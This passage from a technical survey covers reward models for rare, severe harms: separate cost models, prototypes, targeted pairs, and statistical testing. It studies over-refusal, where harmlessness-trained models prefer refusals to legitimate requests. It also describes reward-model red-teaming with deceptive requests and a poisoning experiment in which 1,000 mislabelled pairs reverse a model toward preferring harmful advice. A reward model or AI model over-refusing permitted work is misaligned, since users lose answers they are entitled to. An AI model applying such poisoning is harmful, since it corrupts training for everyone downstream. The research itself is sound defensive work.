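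ArmoRM was more accurate than the model that supplied its backbone on RewardBench's safety pairs (92.2% vs. 87.8%), difficult chat (76.8% vs. 65.1%) and reasoning (97.3% vs. 86.4%), but less accurate on easy chat (96.9% vs. 99.4%). New layers on a frozen backbone can therefore improve safety judgments while slightly reducing accuracy on easy chat. However, those layers also learned from additional data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the design. Wang and colleagues also did not balance the data by harm or test rare harms.

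The gate also makes the model harder to audit. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining the internals of reward models, does not reduce ArmoRM to a single scoring direction for detailed analysis, because the effective direction changes with the prompt. An auditor would have to check how much weight the gate gives to safety on each type of dangerous request, including requests disguised as fiction or chemistry homework.

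### Giving harm its own model

Decoupled training trains a model in stages but can still produce a single score learned from a single preference label. Some developers instead train one model for helpfulness and another for harm.

In Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues asked annotators to judge the two qualities separately. They trained the reward model on the helpfulness labels with the Bradley-Terry loss. For the cost model, where a higher score means more harm, they used

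loss = −log σ(cost of more harmful response − cost of less harmful response) − Σ log σ(s × cost)

where the sum covers both responses, and s is 1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. The second part gives the cost a meaningful zero, with harmful responses above it and harmless ones below. An ordinary reward model has no such point.

The policy then maximises

average reward − λ × (average cost + d)

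where d sets how strict the limit is, and the multiplier λ is the adaptive penalty mentioned earlier, which rises while the average cost is over the limit. If the cost on 0.1% of prompts jumps from −1 to +5, the average rises by only 0.006, so a rare harm hardly affects λ.

Annotators agreed more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69.0% and 66.5%) than when they gave one overall preference (61.7%). Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Every round also added new preference data, and the last two added prompts from people deliberately attacking the model, so the split alone does not explain the drop.

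A more direct comparison used responses from the first round. Training on one overall preference improved helpfulness noticeably but improved harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did. Dai and colleagues also tried subtracting the cost at seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100, and none balanced the two goals as well as the adaptive multiplier. Using a plain safety classifier's output as the cost was also much less effective. This suggests that comparing how harmful two responses are provides information that yes-or-no labels lack, which would matter for severity.

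The table compares Meta's two reward models for *Llama 2*. It shows the percentage of pairs that each model ranked correctly, both overall and among pairs where annotators had called the preferred response significantly better.

| Test pairs | Safety model | Helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, all | 64.5 | 62.8 |
| Safety, significantly better | 94.3 | 89.9 |
| Helpfulness, all | 56.2 | 63.2 |
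| Helpfulness, significantly better | 64.6 | 80.7 |

The safety model gains less than two points over all safety pairs, but on the clearest ones it cuts the error rate from 10.1% to 5.7%. Meta trained the helpfulness model partly on safety data. It also included 10% helpfulness data in the safety model's training, which improved that model's accuracy on pairs where both responses were safe. Such pairs made up 47% of Meta's safety data. Both responses were unsafe in another 35%, and in the remaining 18% annotators preferred a safe response to an unsafe one.

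Ji and colleagues compared the two kinds of labels in PKU-SafeRLHF by fine-tuning three small Llama-based models. The table shows how often each fine-tuned model's answers beat those of the model it started from.

| Starting model | Helpfulness, single preference | Helpfulness, dual | Harmlessness, single preference | Harmlessness, dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 1 | 81.4% | 87.3% | 86.1% | 86.5% |
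| Alpaca 2 | 84.3% | 87.4% | 88.6% | 94.0% |
| Alpaca 3 | 82.5% | 87.8% | 86.8% | 92.5% |

Dual labels did better than single labels in every comparison, though barely for harmlessness in Alpaca 1. But Ji and colleagues used Safe RLHF with dual labels and standard reinforcement learning with single labels, so some of the advantage may come from the cost limit and its multiplier.

### Rare categories within the harm data

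Separating harm data from everyday preferences stops those preferences from outnumbering examples of harm, but it leaves the proportions among harms unchanged. A cost model trained on BeaverTails would still be trained on far more examples of violence than of child abuse. The severity classifier for PKU-SafeRLHF was trained on safety data, yet it placed 85% of moderate harms at the right level and did much worse on severe ones.

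Adding safety data of every kind may reduce the worst results without solving this problem. Meta kept about 900,000 helpfulness samples fixed and increased the safety data from zero to about 100,000 samples. The policy's lowest safety scores gradually disappeared, while average helpfulness stayed level. But the scores came from Meta's own reward models, so the test couldn't reveal a harm that the safety model missed.

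Developers can use the methods for rare groups when training the cost model. Decoupled training should suit a cost model better than an ordinary reward model, because each response has its own harm label, just as each image has its own class. A developer could train the cost model on all the harm data, freeze its backbone and retrain the final layer on equal numbers of examples from each type of severe harm. This combination is an inference from separate experiments.

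### Conflict inside a single model

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, studied what happens when helpfulness and harmlessness data are not split. They trained 54 reward models on HH-RLHF, using six small language models, three random seeds and three training sets (helpfulness pairs, harmlessness pairs or both).

Training on both helpfulness and harmlessness data often gave worse results than training on only the relevant half. Tanwar and Atanasova measured retention, the share of pairs ranked correctly by at least one of the two specialised models that the mixed models also ranked correctly. The harmlessness-only models ranked 95.8% of pairs with dangerous requests correctly, but the mixed models' retention on those pairs was only 43%. Retention was 87% on pairs with offensive requests, and it averaged 62% on harmlessness tasks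 and 57% on helpfulness tasks.

Those averages exaggerate the loss. If all three models guessed at random between two responses, the mixed model's retention would be 50%, which would look like a loss even though the models had learned nothing. The result for dangerous requests is more convincing because one specialised model was nearly always right.

Imbalance may explain part of the damage. *Llama 2* lists 122,387 helpfulness pairs and 43,966 harmlessness pairs in HH-RLHF. If the mixed models used all of them, helpfulness had nearly three times as much influence at the start. Tanwar and Atanasova found evidence that the two goals also conflict. Nearly half of the neurons most active for each goal were shared, and copying their activity from the two specialised models into the mixed model pushed it in opposite directions.

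That is a reason for caution about shared backbones. If the two goals interfere inside the backbone, a new final layer can use only the information the backbone retains. Larger backbones may have enough capacity to avoid this interference, but the experiment did not include any.

The specialised harmlessness-only models had mostly learned to prefer refusals. They were right on 98.7% of pairs with requests that an assistant should refuse, but on only 5.8% of pairs with requests that sound dangerous and deserve an answer.

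### Specialists for groups of users

*PAFO* is designed to keep the benefit of specialised models without running several at once. It fine-tunes a copy of the reward model for each minority group, then trains one final model to reproduce the score gap that the relevant group's model gives to each pair. The final model is also trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on the original labels. The table shows accuracy in percent on two datasets of users with different tastes.

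| Method | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 56.7 | 87.9 | 31.5 | 78.8 |
| Reweighting | 73.3 | 90.1 | 72.7 | 76.4 |
| *PAFO* | 75.0 | 91.1 | 74.5 | 78.7 |

Reweighting achieved most of the improvement for minorities. On DSP, it lowered accuracy for the majority by 2.4 points, whereas *PAFO* hardly reduced it. On Personal-LLM, both methods improved accuracy for the majority too.

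A rare harm would be harder to handle, because a copy fine-tuned on 100 pairs may give unreliable score gaps, which the final model would learn to reproduce. *PAFO*'s model also receives each user's identity and past behaviour, which help it identify whose taste to apply, while a harm model has to identify the relevant group from the prompt and response alone.

A reward model can learn a safety preference that all users share even when one group supplies much more preference data than others. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, simulated moving robots whose users had different goals, such as standing still or running fast, but all wanted the robot to avoid unsafe states. One group of users supplied ten times as much preference data as the others. The learned reward still ranked safe behaviour above unsafe behaviour, but it overvalued behaviour that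 suited the majority's goal.

Lin and Brown also proved that, with unlimited data, the learned reward ranks every safe sequence of actions above every unsafe one if all users care enough about safety for it to outweigh their other goals. This proof offers little reassurance about rare harms in preference data. In the experiment, only the users' goals were imbalanced, and every user's preferences followed the safety rule. If annotators seldom see a harm or fail to notice it, their preferences will not consistently favor avoiding it.

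They also found that when they added the learned reward to the reward for a new task, performance depended heavily on the weight they chose. They got better results by learning safe skills from the preferences and then training a second policy to choose among those skills.

### Which score decides borderline prompts

Separate models need a rule for combining their scores, and that rule is difficult to choose. In an invented example, a nurse asks what dose of paracetamol damages the liver, and another user asks for help poisoning someone. In both cases, a full answer scores 3 points higher than a refusal on helpfulness, and the refusal has a harm score of −2. The harm model makes a small mistake on each full answer. It rates the answer to the nurse as slightly harmful, at 0.5. Because it was trained on few examples of this kind of poisoning, it gives the answer to the second user a score of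 −0.5, on the harmless side of zero.

| Rule | The nurse gets an answer if | The poisoner gets a refusal if |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness minus ν × cost | ν is below 1.2 | ν is above 2 |
| Weighted average chosen for each prompt | safety's weight is below 0.55 | safety's weight is above 0.67 |
| Switch between scores | the rule uses helpfulness | the rule uses safety |

No fixed ν gets both cases right. The adaptive multiplier λ in Safe RLHF has the same thresholds, and it also changes during training. A run of harmful answers to other prompts can raise λ above 1.2 and make the model refuse to answer the nurse, even though nothing about the original answer has changed.

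A rule that depends on the prompt can get both cases right, but only if it can tell the two requests apart. The decision then depends on the part of the system that reads the prompt, which can also miss rare harms. ArmoRM's gate uses the prompt to set the weights on its different scores. Meta used only the safety score for prompts tagged as likely to provoke unsafe responses, and, as described earlier, for any response with a safety score below 0.15.

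Switching creates a sharp jump at the threshold. Suppose a response to an untagged prompt scores 0.90 for helpfulness. Its reward is based on that score if its safety score is 0.16, but on the safety score if that is 0.14. Meta converted these scores to log-odds before standardising them, so a difference of 0.02 in safety changes the unstandardised reward by about 4 points. Small errors near the threshold can therefore have a large effect on the policy.

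Tagging every doubtful prompt as unsafe would also risk needless refusals. If the safety model resembled the harmlessness-only models in the 54-model experiment, it would prefer a refusal on nearly all of these prompts. Meta saw a milder version of this problem as it added safety data. Its policy wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary helpfulness prompts but a much larger share of 210 borderline ones, which included a request for the recipe for a sweet called Christmas Crack.

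*Equilibrate RLHF* (Tan, Jiang et al., 2025) found that the effect of more safety data depends on the kind of prompt. Policies soon learned to respond safely to prompts with malicious intent, and further examples added little. On prompts that a model could recognize as dangerous only if it knew a particular fact, safety kept improving as the researchers added data, while general ability tended to decline. In one of their examples, the model has to know that acetomorphine is heroin, whereas acetaminophen is a common painkiller.

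After training with their method on 14,000 safety examples, mostly of the second kind, 90.2% of a Llama 3 model's responses to real harmful prompts were safe, compared with 77.5% after ordinary preference training on 60,000 safety examples. The method also changed the training loss, so the choice of examples was not the only difference. If a reward model confuses the two drugs, its backbone would have to learn the difference from the examples before a new final layer or a gate could use it.

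## Tail prototypes and new comparisons for rare harms

If a reward model confuses heroin with a painkiller, its training pairs lacked the information needed to tell them apart, and weights, margins and offsets cannot add it. New preference pairs can add it directly. Prototypes help indirectly, by letting the model represent a rare group with features it learned from common ones.

### A memory of class vectors

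Liu, Miao and colleagues (2019), in *Large-Scale Long-Tailed Recognition in an Open World*, the paper that introduced ImageNet-LT, gave an image classifier a memory with one vector per class. Each vector is a centroid, roughly the average of the vectors of that class's images. Training pulls every image's vector towards its own centroid and pushes it away from the others. The network then classifies an image in five steps:

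1. The backbone turns the image into a vector, called the direct feature.
2. A small network uses the direct feature to calculate a coefficient for each centroid. Multiplying the centroids by their coefficients and adding them up gives the memory feature.
3. Another small network calculates a number between −1 and 1 for each coordinate, which determines how much of the memory feature to add there.
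4. The network adds this share of the memory feature to the direct feature and divides the sum by γ, the distance from the direct feature to the nearest centroid.
5. The final layer classifies the result.

Suppose the direct feature is (1, 2), the centroids are (4, 0) and (0, 2), and both coefficients are 0.5. The memory feature is then (2, 1). If step 3 gives 0.5 and 0.8, the network scales the memory feature to (1, 0.8) and adds it to the direct feature to get (2, 2.8). The nearest centroid is 1 away, so dividing by that distance changes nothing. If an unfamiliar image were 4 away from its nearest centroid, the network would divide its vector by 4, and the smaller vector is a sign to the final layer that the image may belong to no known class.

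In one example, the memory helped the network recognise a rooster, a rare class, by adding features for a bird's head, a round shape and a dotted texture. In another, the memory added features for the shapes of a nose and eyes, and the network misclassified the image as an airplane.

On ImageNet-LT, the full method raised accuracy on classes with fewer than 20 images from 0.4% to 18.5%, and on classes with more than 100 images from 40.9% to 43.2%. The best competing method reached 17.9% on the rare classes but only 35.8% on the common ones. The competing methods also used class-balanced sampling, so it may explain much of the gain on rare classes. Liu and colleagues' method has a clearer advantage on common classes, where it did not lose accuracy. The method also included a new attention mechanism, so the memory does not account for the whole improvement.

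Rare harms may share features with common ones. Instructions for an unusual poison, like other harmful instructions, list quantities, give steps and explain how to avoid detection. A memory could add those features to a reward model's vector before the final layer calculates the score.

In a reward model, however, step 4 could make a harmful answer score higher than a refusal. Dividing an unfamiliar response's vector by a large γ moves its score towards a fixed value, say zero, which still counts as an ordinary score rather than as "unknown". If a familiar refusal scores −1 and an unfamiliar harmful answer would score −4, dividing the answer's score by 5 raises it to −0.8, above the refusal's. A developer who borrows the method should leave out this division and use γ only to decide which responses people should read.

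### The Prototypical Reward Network

*Prototypical Reward Network for Data-Efficient RLHF* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) added prototypes to a reward model based on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Some prototypes represent preferred responses and others represent rejected ones. Each starts as the average of two examples.

The backbone turns a prompt and response into a vector. The model measures the vector's squared distance to the prototypes of one kind, preferred or rejected, and gives closer prototypes more weight. The weighted average of those prototypes replaces the original vector, and a linear layer turns this average into a score. Training uses the Bradley-Terry loss plus a term that keeps the average distance between prototypes near a set value. When an example is too far from every prototype, the model creates a new prototype from that example.

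The table shows the percentage of test pairs that the reward models ranked correctly after training on 5%, 20% or all of three datasets.

| Dataset | Pairs at 5% | Plain, 5% | Prototypes, 5% | Plain, 20% | Prototypes, 20% | Plain, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT answers | 979 | 57.5 | 58.9 | 58.4 | 60.6 | 60.2 |
| Synthetic instructions | 1,657 | 99.0 | 99.4 | 99.5 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| Summaries | 9,692 | 65.4 | 67.7 | 67.5 | 68.7 | 68.9 |

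With a fifth of the data, the prototype model roughly matched a plain model trained on all of it. The gain was small, because the plain model lost only one or two points when trained on a fifth of the data. In a small test on toxicity data, prototypes raised the score from 0.574 to 0.588 with the smallest sample and from 0.633 to 0.654 with the largest.

These results come directly from reward models, but they concern a shortage of data in general rather than in one group. Even the smallest sample had 979 pairs, nearly ten times as many as the rare group in the earlier example, and it covered the same mix of judgments as the test. A prototype for rejected responses may also combine dangerous answers with wordy ones. The rule for creating prototypes could give a rare harm its own prototype if its examples are far enough from all the others, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

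### A prototype for each harm

A developer could instead build prototypes for harms. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) does this to steer a language model while it writes. For each category of harm, it averages the vectors of unsafe examples into one prototype and those of safe examples into another, then measures which one a new vector is more similar to. In a reward model, the comparison could set a penalty:

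new score = old score − λ × (distance to safe prototype − distance to unsafe prototype)

with no penalty when the safe prototype is closer. The comparison must use the response's vector, because a penalty based on the prompt alone would cancel within each pair.

Suppose each response's vector has two coordinates. The first measures how much the response is about poisons, and the second measures the extent to which it gives usable instructions for hurting someone. The unsafe prototype, averaged from poisoning instructions, is at (4, 3). The developer can build the safe prototype from everyday answers, which puts it at (0, 0), or from safe answers about poisons, which puts it at (4, 0). The table gives the distances.

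| Response | Position | To unsafe prototype | To everyday safe prototype | To safe prototype about poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New poisoning instructions | (4, 4) | 1.0 | 5.7 | 4.0 |
| Correct answer to a nurse about overdoses | (4, 0.5) | 2.5 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| Instructions for disabling a car's brakes | (0, 3) | 4.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Agreement with a user's delusion | (0, 0.5) | 4.7 | 0.5 | 4.0 |

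If the safe prototype comes from everyday safe answers, the answer to the nurse gets a penalty of 1.5λ because it is about poisons, while the brake instructions get no penalty because they are about something else. Both errors occur because the unsafe prototype mostly represents the topic. Building the safe prototype from safe answers about poisons fixes them, because the two prototypes then differ only in harm.

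Neither version catches the response that agrees with a delusion. That response is harmful but contains no instructions, so it looks like an everyday answer in both coordinates. A developer can use distance to send a new harm to a human reader if it is far from every prototype. But this harm lies next to harmless text, so the backbone has to learn a feature that separates the two before distance can help.

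A single prototype can also fail when a harm takes different forms. *Inflated Episodic Memory With Region Self Attention for Long Tailed Visual Recognition* (2020) criticises the memory used by Liu and colleagues because one vector may not represent a whole class. Suppose a self-harm category contains explicit methods at (−4, 1) and gentle encouragement at (4, 1). The unsafe prototype is their average, (0, 1), which resembles neither. If the safe prototype is at (0, 0), an explicit method is 4.0 from the unsafe prototype and 4.1 from the safe one, so it gets almost no penalty. A harmless response at (0, 0.8) gets a larger penalty because it is much closer to the unsafe prototype. Using several prototypes for the category would fix this, but splitting 100 examples among ten prototypes leaves only ten for each.

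### Prototypes in harm classifiers

Experiments on harm classifiers suggest that about 50 examples per class can be enough to build a prototype. *HatePrototypes* (Proskurina, Carpentier and Velcin, 2025) averaged the vectors of hateful and harmless texts and assigned each new text to the class with the more similar average. Prototypes made from 50 examples per class did almost as well as those made from 500, while those made from five did much worse in some tests. For Llama-Guard-3-1B, a small safety classifier, prototypes raised the F1 score on a dataset of implied social bias from 52.1 to 70.3 without any fine-tuning. But the prototypes came from the same dataset as the test, while the classifier's usual output covers unsafe content in general.

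Proskurina and colleagues also found both of the failures in the example. Incitement was the most difficult of the four types of implied hate they examined. Models fine-tuned on other datasets recognised only 40–58% of it, partly because the writers phrased calls to action as neutral or even positive statements. The hateful and harmless prototypes were close together because both kinds of text mention the same groups. They suggest building separate prototypes for each group from hateful and neutral texts about it, much like the safe answers about poisons above.

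The measure of distance also affects how well prototypes work. In *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*, Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2025) used prototypes to recognise harmful prompts. With ordinary distance in the last layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the average F1 score was 77.2. Mahalanobis distance, which divides differences in each direction by how much vectors normally vary in that direction, raised the score to 86.3, and combining several layers raised it further to 88.3.

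In the example, if responses normally vary by 4 in topic but only by 1 in harm, the nurse's answer is 1.1 from the everyday safe prototype and 2.5 from the unsafe one, so it gets no penalty. The brake instructions are now closer to the unsafe prototype, so they do get one. Chrabąszcz and colleagues estimate this variation from safe and harmful examples together. A reward model could therefore use mostly common responses to estimate variation, and would need the rare ones mainly to estimate the rare group's average.

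The method needed about 1,000 training prompts to become competitive, and these covered harmful requests in general rather than one rare harm. When the Llama model refused every prompt that the detector flagged, the share of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer fell from 36.2% to 15.5%, but wrongful refusals rose from 2.5% to 5.9%.

If one safe and one unsafe prototype share a measure of variation, the boundary between them is flat, so they can separate only what an ideal linear probe could also separate. But they need fewer examples than a probe, because a developer only has to estimate two averages.

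### Circuits for rare cases

Liu (2025) proposes in *Circuit-Aware Reward Training* that reward models process rare cases in specialised circuits, which are groups of neurons that work together. The idea comes from research on how language models process rare words. Because these circuits get little training, they might give unreliable scores that a policy could exploit.

To find the reward model's circuits for rare cases, a developer would look for neurons that are much more active on rare cases than on common ones, group those that tend to be active together, and change their activity to see whether the score changes. The developer would then generate examples that activate the least reliable circuits and train the model on those examples.

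This remains a hypothesis, because Liu reports no experiments. The paper states an upper bound on the error for rare cases without deriving it. One term of that bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rare examples, so four times as many examples would halve it. The proposed losses need a target score for each response, which preference pairs do not provide. Liu acknowledges that circuits may overlap, and the shared neurons that Tanwar and Atanasova found suggest they often do.

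### Why matched pairs teach more than copies

New pairs do not depend on such a hypothesis, but their design matters. Bradley-Terry training moves the final layer's weights in the direction of the preferred response's vector minus the rejected one's. Suppose each vector has two components, detail and harm, in that order.

| Pair | Preferred | Rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal beats poisoning instructions | (0, 0) | (3, 3) | (−3, −3) |
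| Full answer to a nurse beats a refusal | (3, 0) | (0, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Detailed safe answer beats poisoning instructions | (3, 0) | (3, 3) | (0, −3) |

The pair in the top row lowers the weight on detail as much as the weight on harm. Oversampling it lowers both further, so the reward model learns to prefer short refusals as well as harmless answers. The harmlessness-only models described earlier had roughly this problem and favoured refusals almost everywhere.

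Adding the nurse's pair cancels the push against detail and leaves only the push against harm. A single pair can have the same effect if it uses a detailed safe answer to the poisoner's own request. That answer might explain the legal consequences and what to do if someone has already swallowed the poison, and offer help with the conflict behind the request.

Generated pairs can contain subtler shortcuts. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) had language models write pairs of harmful and sound advice. They matched the two responses for length and hedging. They generated the two responses in separate passes, because a model that writes both at once may give them contrasting styles. In half of the pairs the harmful advice was to do something dangerous, and in the other half it was to leave out something necessary, so a reward model could not succeed just by favouring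 caution. Sound answers did not send the user to a doctor when a direct answer was safe.

### Collecting pairs where the model fails

Targeted collection can start by sampling more responses to the existing dangerous prompts. In the earlier example, two responses to each of 100 prompts yielded about ten useful pairs. If each response has a 5% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response among 32 is 1 − 0.95^32, or 81%, so about 81 of the 100 prompts would yield useful pairs. Someone has to find the harmful responses among the 3,200, and a classifier that helps with the search may miss the most unusual ones.

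The variety of unsafe examples matters as well as their number. Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026), in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, compared sets of unsafe responses used for safety training. Attacks succeeded on 24% of prompts after training on a deliberately varied set, and on 36% after training on a set produced by ordinary sampling.

Red-teaming can also target the reward model. In *ARES*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a language model write deceptive requests, each with a harmful response and a safe one. They then checked whether the policy answered harmfully and whether the reward model scored harmful responses too highly. The failures were most serious when both models failed, because reinforcement learning would then reward the policy's mistake.

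Researchers retrained a 4-billion-parameter reward model on the pairs it had misjudged, along with general helpfulness data and examples of harmless requests that models tend to refuse. Its average accuracy on RewardBench's safety pairs rose from 93.2% to 97.6%, and its accuracy on the DoNotAnswer subset rose from 78.7% to 94.8%. This is direct evidence that new pairs can improve a reward model's judgment of harm.

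However, the search began from a fixed list of topics and kept only requests that another safety model flagged as harmful, so the training data would omit any harm that was missing from the list or that the model failed to flag. The search also concentrated on the kinds of request that had already succeeded, though Liang and colleagues capped this.

### REFORM's search for misjudged responses

REFORM uses the reward model's own scores to find its mistakes. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, tested it on reward models based on Mistral 7B, trained on 42,537 pairs from Anthropic's HH dataset and 75,077 from BeaverTails. The method has four steps:

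1. Choose the 5% of training pairs with the lowest Bradley-Terry loss, which earlier work found to be especially influential.
2. Generate a new good response to each prompt. A policy trained on the preferences proposes likely next words, and the search picks those that lower the reward model's score while keeping the text fluent.
3. Generate a new bad response in the opposite way. A policy trained on reversed preferences proposes the words, and the search picks those that raise the score.
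4. Keep a new good response only if it scores below the original bad one, and a new bad response only if it scores above the original good one. Add these pairs with the correct labels and retrain the reward model.

The retrained models were less sensitive on average to padding, repetition and misspelled harmful words, but not to capitalised harmful words. Accuracy on unchanged test pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on HH and from 68.8% to 67.0% on BeaverTails. Each test set had 512 pairs, so the drops were about three pairs on HH and nine on BeaverTails, which could be due to chance. Another language model rated responses from policies trained or selected with the new BeaverTails model as slightly less harmful.

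REFORM starts its search from the pairs with the lowest loss, which makes it poorly suited to rare harms. The reward model already ranks those pairs correctly by a wide margin, so the search would never start from the 100 misjudged pairs in the earlier example. A developer could start from audited rare pairs instead, although Pathmanathan and Huang did not test this.

The labels are another weakness, because they depend on which policy wrote the response. If the policy trained on the preferences has the same blind spot as the reward model, some of its "good" responses may be harmful, and REFORM would teach the reward model to score them higher. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest collecting human judgments on the new pairs. They do not claim that the method finds every failure or explains why one occurs.

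### How 1,000 pairs reversed a reward model

A small set of wrong labels can damage a reward model far beyond the subject those labels cover. In October 2026, Puri and Prakash took two open reward models trained on 26 million preference pairs and fine-tuned them on 1,000 pairs from either medicine or finance, deliberately labelling the harmful advice as better.

They then tested the models on 799 pairs of harmful and sound advice from eight domains that a different language model had written. The Llama-based reward model originally scored the sound advice higher in every pair. After the financial training, it scored the harmful advice higher in 97.3% of pairs from the seven other domains, which included law, sport and home safety. After the medical training, the figure was 86.0%, ranging from 55% for relationships to 100% for home safety.

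A general test would hardly have revealed this. The model's overall score on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, fell from 83.8% to 79.0% after the financial training and to 78.5% after the medical training. Its safety score fell by 6.6 and 11.0 points, so it still judged most of those cases correctly. It had apparently learned to prefer plausible bad advice, but not harmful answers in general.

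Puri and Prakash trained a comparison model on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the label favoured the more polite one. This model preferred harmful advice in only 9.5% of the test pairs, so wrong labels account for most of the reversal. But its average score gap still shrank from 37 points to 3. So a developer who fine-tunes a reward model on a small set may need to readjust the Kullback-Leibler penalty even when every label is right.

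These 1,000 pairs had such a large effect partly because the models trained on nothing else at that stage, whereas ordinary pairs dominated training in the earlier example. Mixing in ordinary pairs, as Liang and colleagues did, should weaken both the intended effect and the side effects. The experiment does not show that 1,000 correct pairs about one harm would improve judgments of seven others, because the original models already made no errors on those tests. It also did not test whether a policy trained with a reversed reward model becomes harmful.

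The reversal had not yet appeared after 10 of 63 training steps, or about 160 pairs. The Llama-based model still preferred sound advice in at least 92% of test pairs, but its average score gap had already shrunk by about three-quarters. A developer could not have predicted the reversal from shrinking gaps alone, because the politeness training shrank them too.

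## Testing sensitivity to rare harms and damage to common judgments

The reward model that learned from 1,000 wrong labels to prefer harmful advice lost only about five points on a general benchmark. A developer who tries any of the methods above therefore needs separate tests for the rare harm and for the ordinary judgments the method might damage.

### Four test sets

| Test set | Contents | Failure it can reveal | Rough size |
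|---|---|---|---|
| Tail set | Prompts that make a severe harm possible, each with a harmful and an acceptable response | The harmful response scores higher | 300 pairs per group |
| Severity set | Two harmful responses to the same prompt, one much worse | The worse harm scores higher | 100 pairs |
| Safe look-alikes | Harmless prompts on dangerous topics, each with a good answer and a refusal | The needless refusal scores higher | 300 pairs |
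| Natural sample | Random pairs from real use | Ordinary judgments get worse | 4,000 pairs |

Developers should build these sets before training and keep their prompts, and close rewordings of them, out of the training data. Some of the acceptable responses in the tail set should be detailed safe answers, so that a reward model can't score well just by favouring refusals.

The natural sample can't replace the tail set, because at 0.1% prevalence it would include only about four tail pairs.

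A developer who compares many settings also needs a second tail set for the final test. Suppose twenty reward models are equally good, and their measured accuracies vary independently with a standard error of 4 points. The one with the best result will look 7 or 8 points better than it is.

For each group, the developer should report the score gap as well as accuracy. Two reward models may both rank 80% of tail pairs correctly, but one might have gaps of −0.1 on its mistakes and the other gaps of −3. Compared with equal scores, and with β at 0.5, a gap of −0.1 multiplies the probability of the harmful response relative to the acceptable one by about 1.2, while a gap of −3 multiplies it by about 400.

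The score gap between two responses can also shrink while the model still ranks them correctly. Tanwar and Atanasova found that reward models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness gave scores closer to zero than specialised models did, even on pairs they ranked correctly. Since each reward model has its own scale, developers should divide the gaps on tail pairs by the typical gap on ordinary pairs before comparing models.

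### How many pairs the tests need

Suppose a reward model ranks 80 of 100 tail pairs correctly. The standard error of its accuracy is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04

or 4 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 71% to 87%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many pairs.

To show with 95% confidence that a model's error rate on tail pairs is below 1%, a developer has to test the model on about 300 tail pairs without seeing a mistake. A model with a 1% error rate would rank all 300 correctly only 0.99^300 = 4.9% of the time. If the model makes one mistake, the developer needs about 475 pairs, and with two mistakes about 630. If 0.1% of pairs in natural data are tail pairs, a developer would have to sort through about 300,000 pairs to find 300, so developers have to collect tail pairs deliberately.

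Even a good model will often fail this test. A model with a true error rate of 0.5% would rank all 300 pairs correctly only 22% of the time. The labels also have to be more accurate than the model is required to be. If 2% of them are wrong, a perfect model will appear to make about six mistakes in 300.

The same arithmetic applies to tests of a policy. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a policy that answers harmfully 0.1% of the time has a 73% chance of giving no harmful answers on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, but the largest test suite in the paper's review has 2,100.

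These figures assume that the pairs are independent. If 100 pairs come from 20 prompts, with five pairs each and a correlation of 0.5 between results on the same prompt, the standard error rises from 4 points to about 7. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for clustered data like this. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical language model evaluations report standard errors that are 40–60% too small.

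Small changes are easier to detect when both reward models are tested on the same pairs. Suppose the old model ranks 60 of 100 tail pairs correctly and the new one ranks 75 correctly, because it corrects 20 of the old model's mistakes and makes 5 new ones. The 15-point gain has a standard error of 4.8 points, compared with 6.5 if each model were tested on a separate set of 100 pairs.

Testing both models on the same pairs reduces the number needed even more for ordinary pairs, where the models usually agree. With separate test sets, a developer would need about 29,000 pairs per model for an 80% chance of detecting a drop in accuracy from 75% to 74%. If both models judge the same pairs and their results differ on only 5% of them, about 3,900 pairs are enough.

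A drop in accuracy on ordinary pairs may be too large to accept even if it isn't statistically significant. Developers should choose the largest acceptable drop in advance, say 1 point, and accept the new model only if the 95% confidence interval rules out a larger one. If the old and new models differ on 5% of 4,000 ordinary pairs, the interval extends about 0.7 points on either side of the measured drop. A measured drop of 0.2 points would pass because the interval ends at about 0.9 points, but a drop of 0.5 points would fail because it ends at about 1.2.

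Splitting the results by harm category makes false positives more likely. If two equally good models are compared in 19 independent tests, each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant difference is 62%. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, offers Holm's correction, under which the smallest of the 19 p-values would have to be below 0.05/19, or 0.0026, to count as significant.

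### What false alarms cost

A cost model or harm classifier that blocks responses also needs to be tested for false alarms. If 0.1% of 100,000 responses are harmful, a classifier with 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate would block 95 harmful responses and 999 harmless ones.

| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful responses | 95 | 5 |
| 99,900 acceptable responses | 999 | 98,901 |

Only 8.7% of the responses the classifier blocks are harmful. On a balanced test set, that figure would be 99%, making the same classifier look far better.

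The classifier prevents 95 misses but causes 999 false alarms, so it is worth using if a miss is more than 10.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

A more sensitive threshold may not be worth using, even for a severe harm. If it raised recall to 99% and the false-alarm rate to 3%, it would catch four more harmful responses but block 1,998 more acceptable ones, or about 500 for each additional harmful response caught. To show that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, the developer needs to test about 3,000 acceptable responses and get no false alarms.

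### Needless refusals

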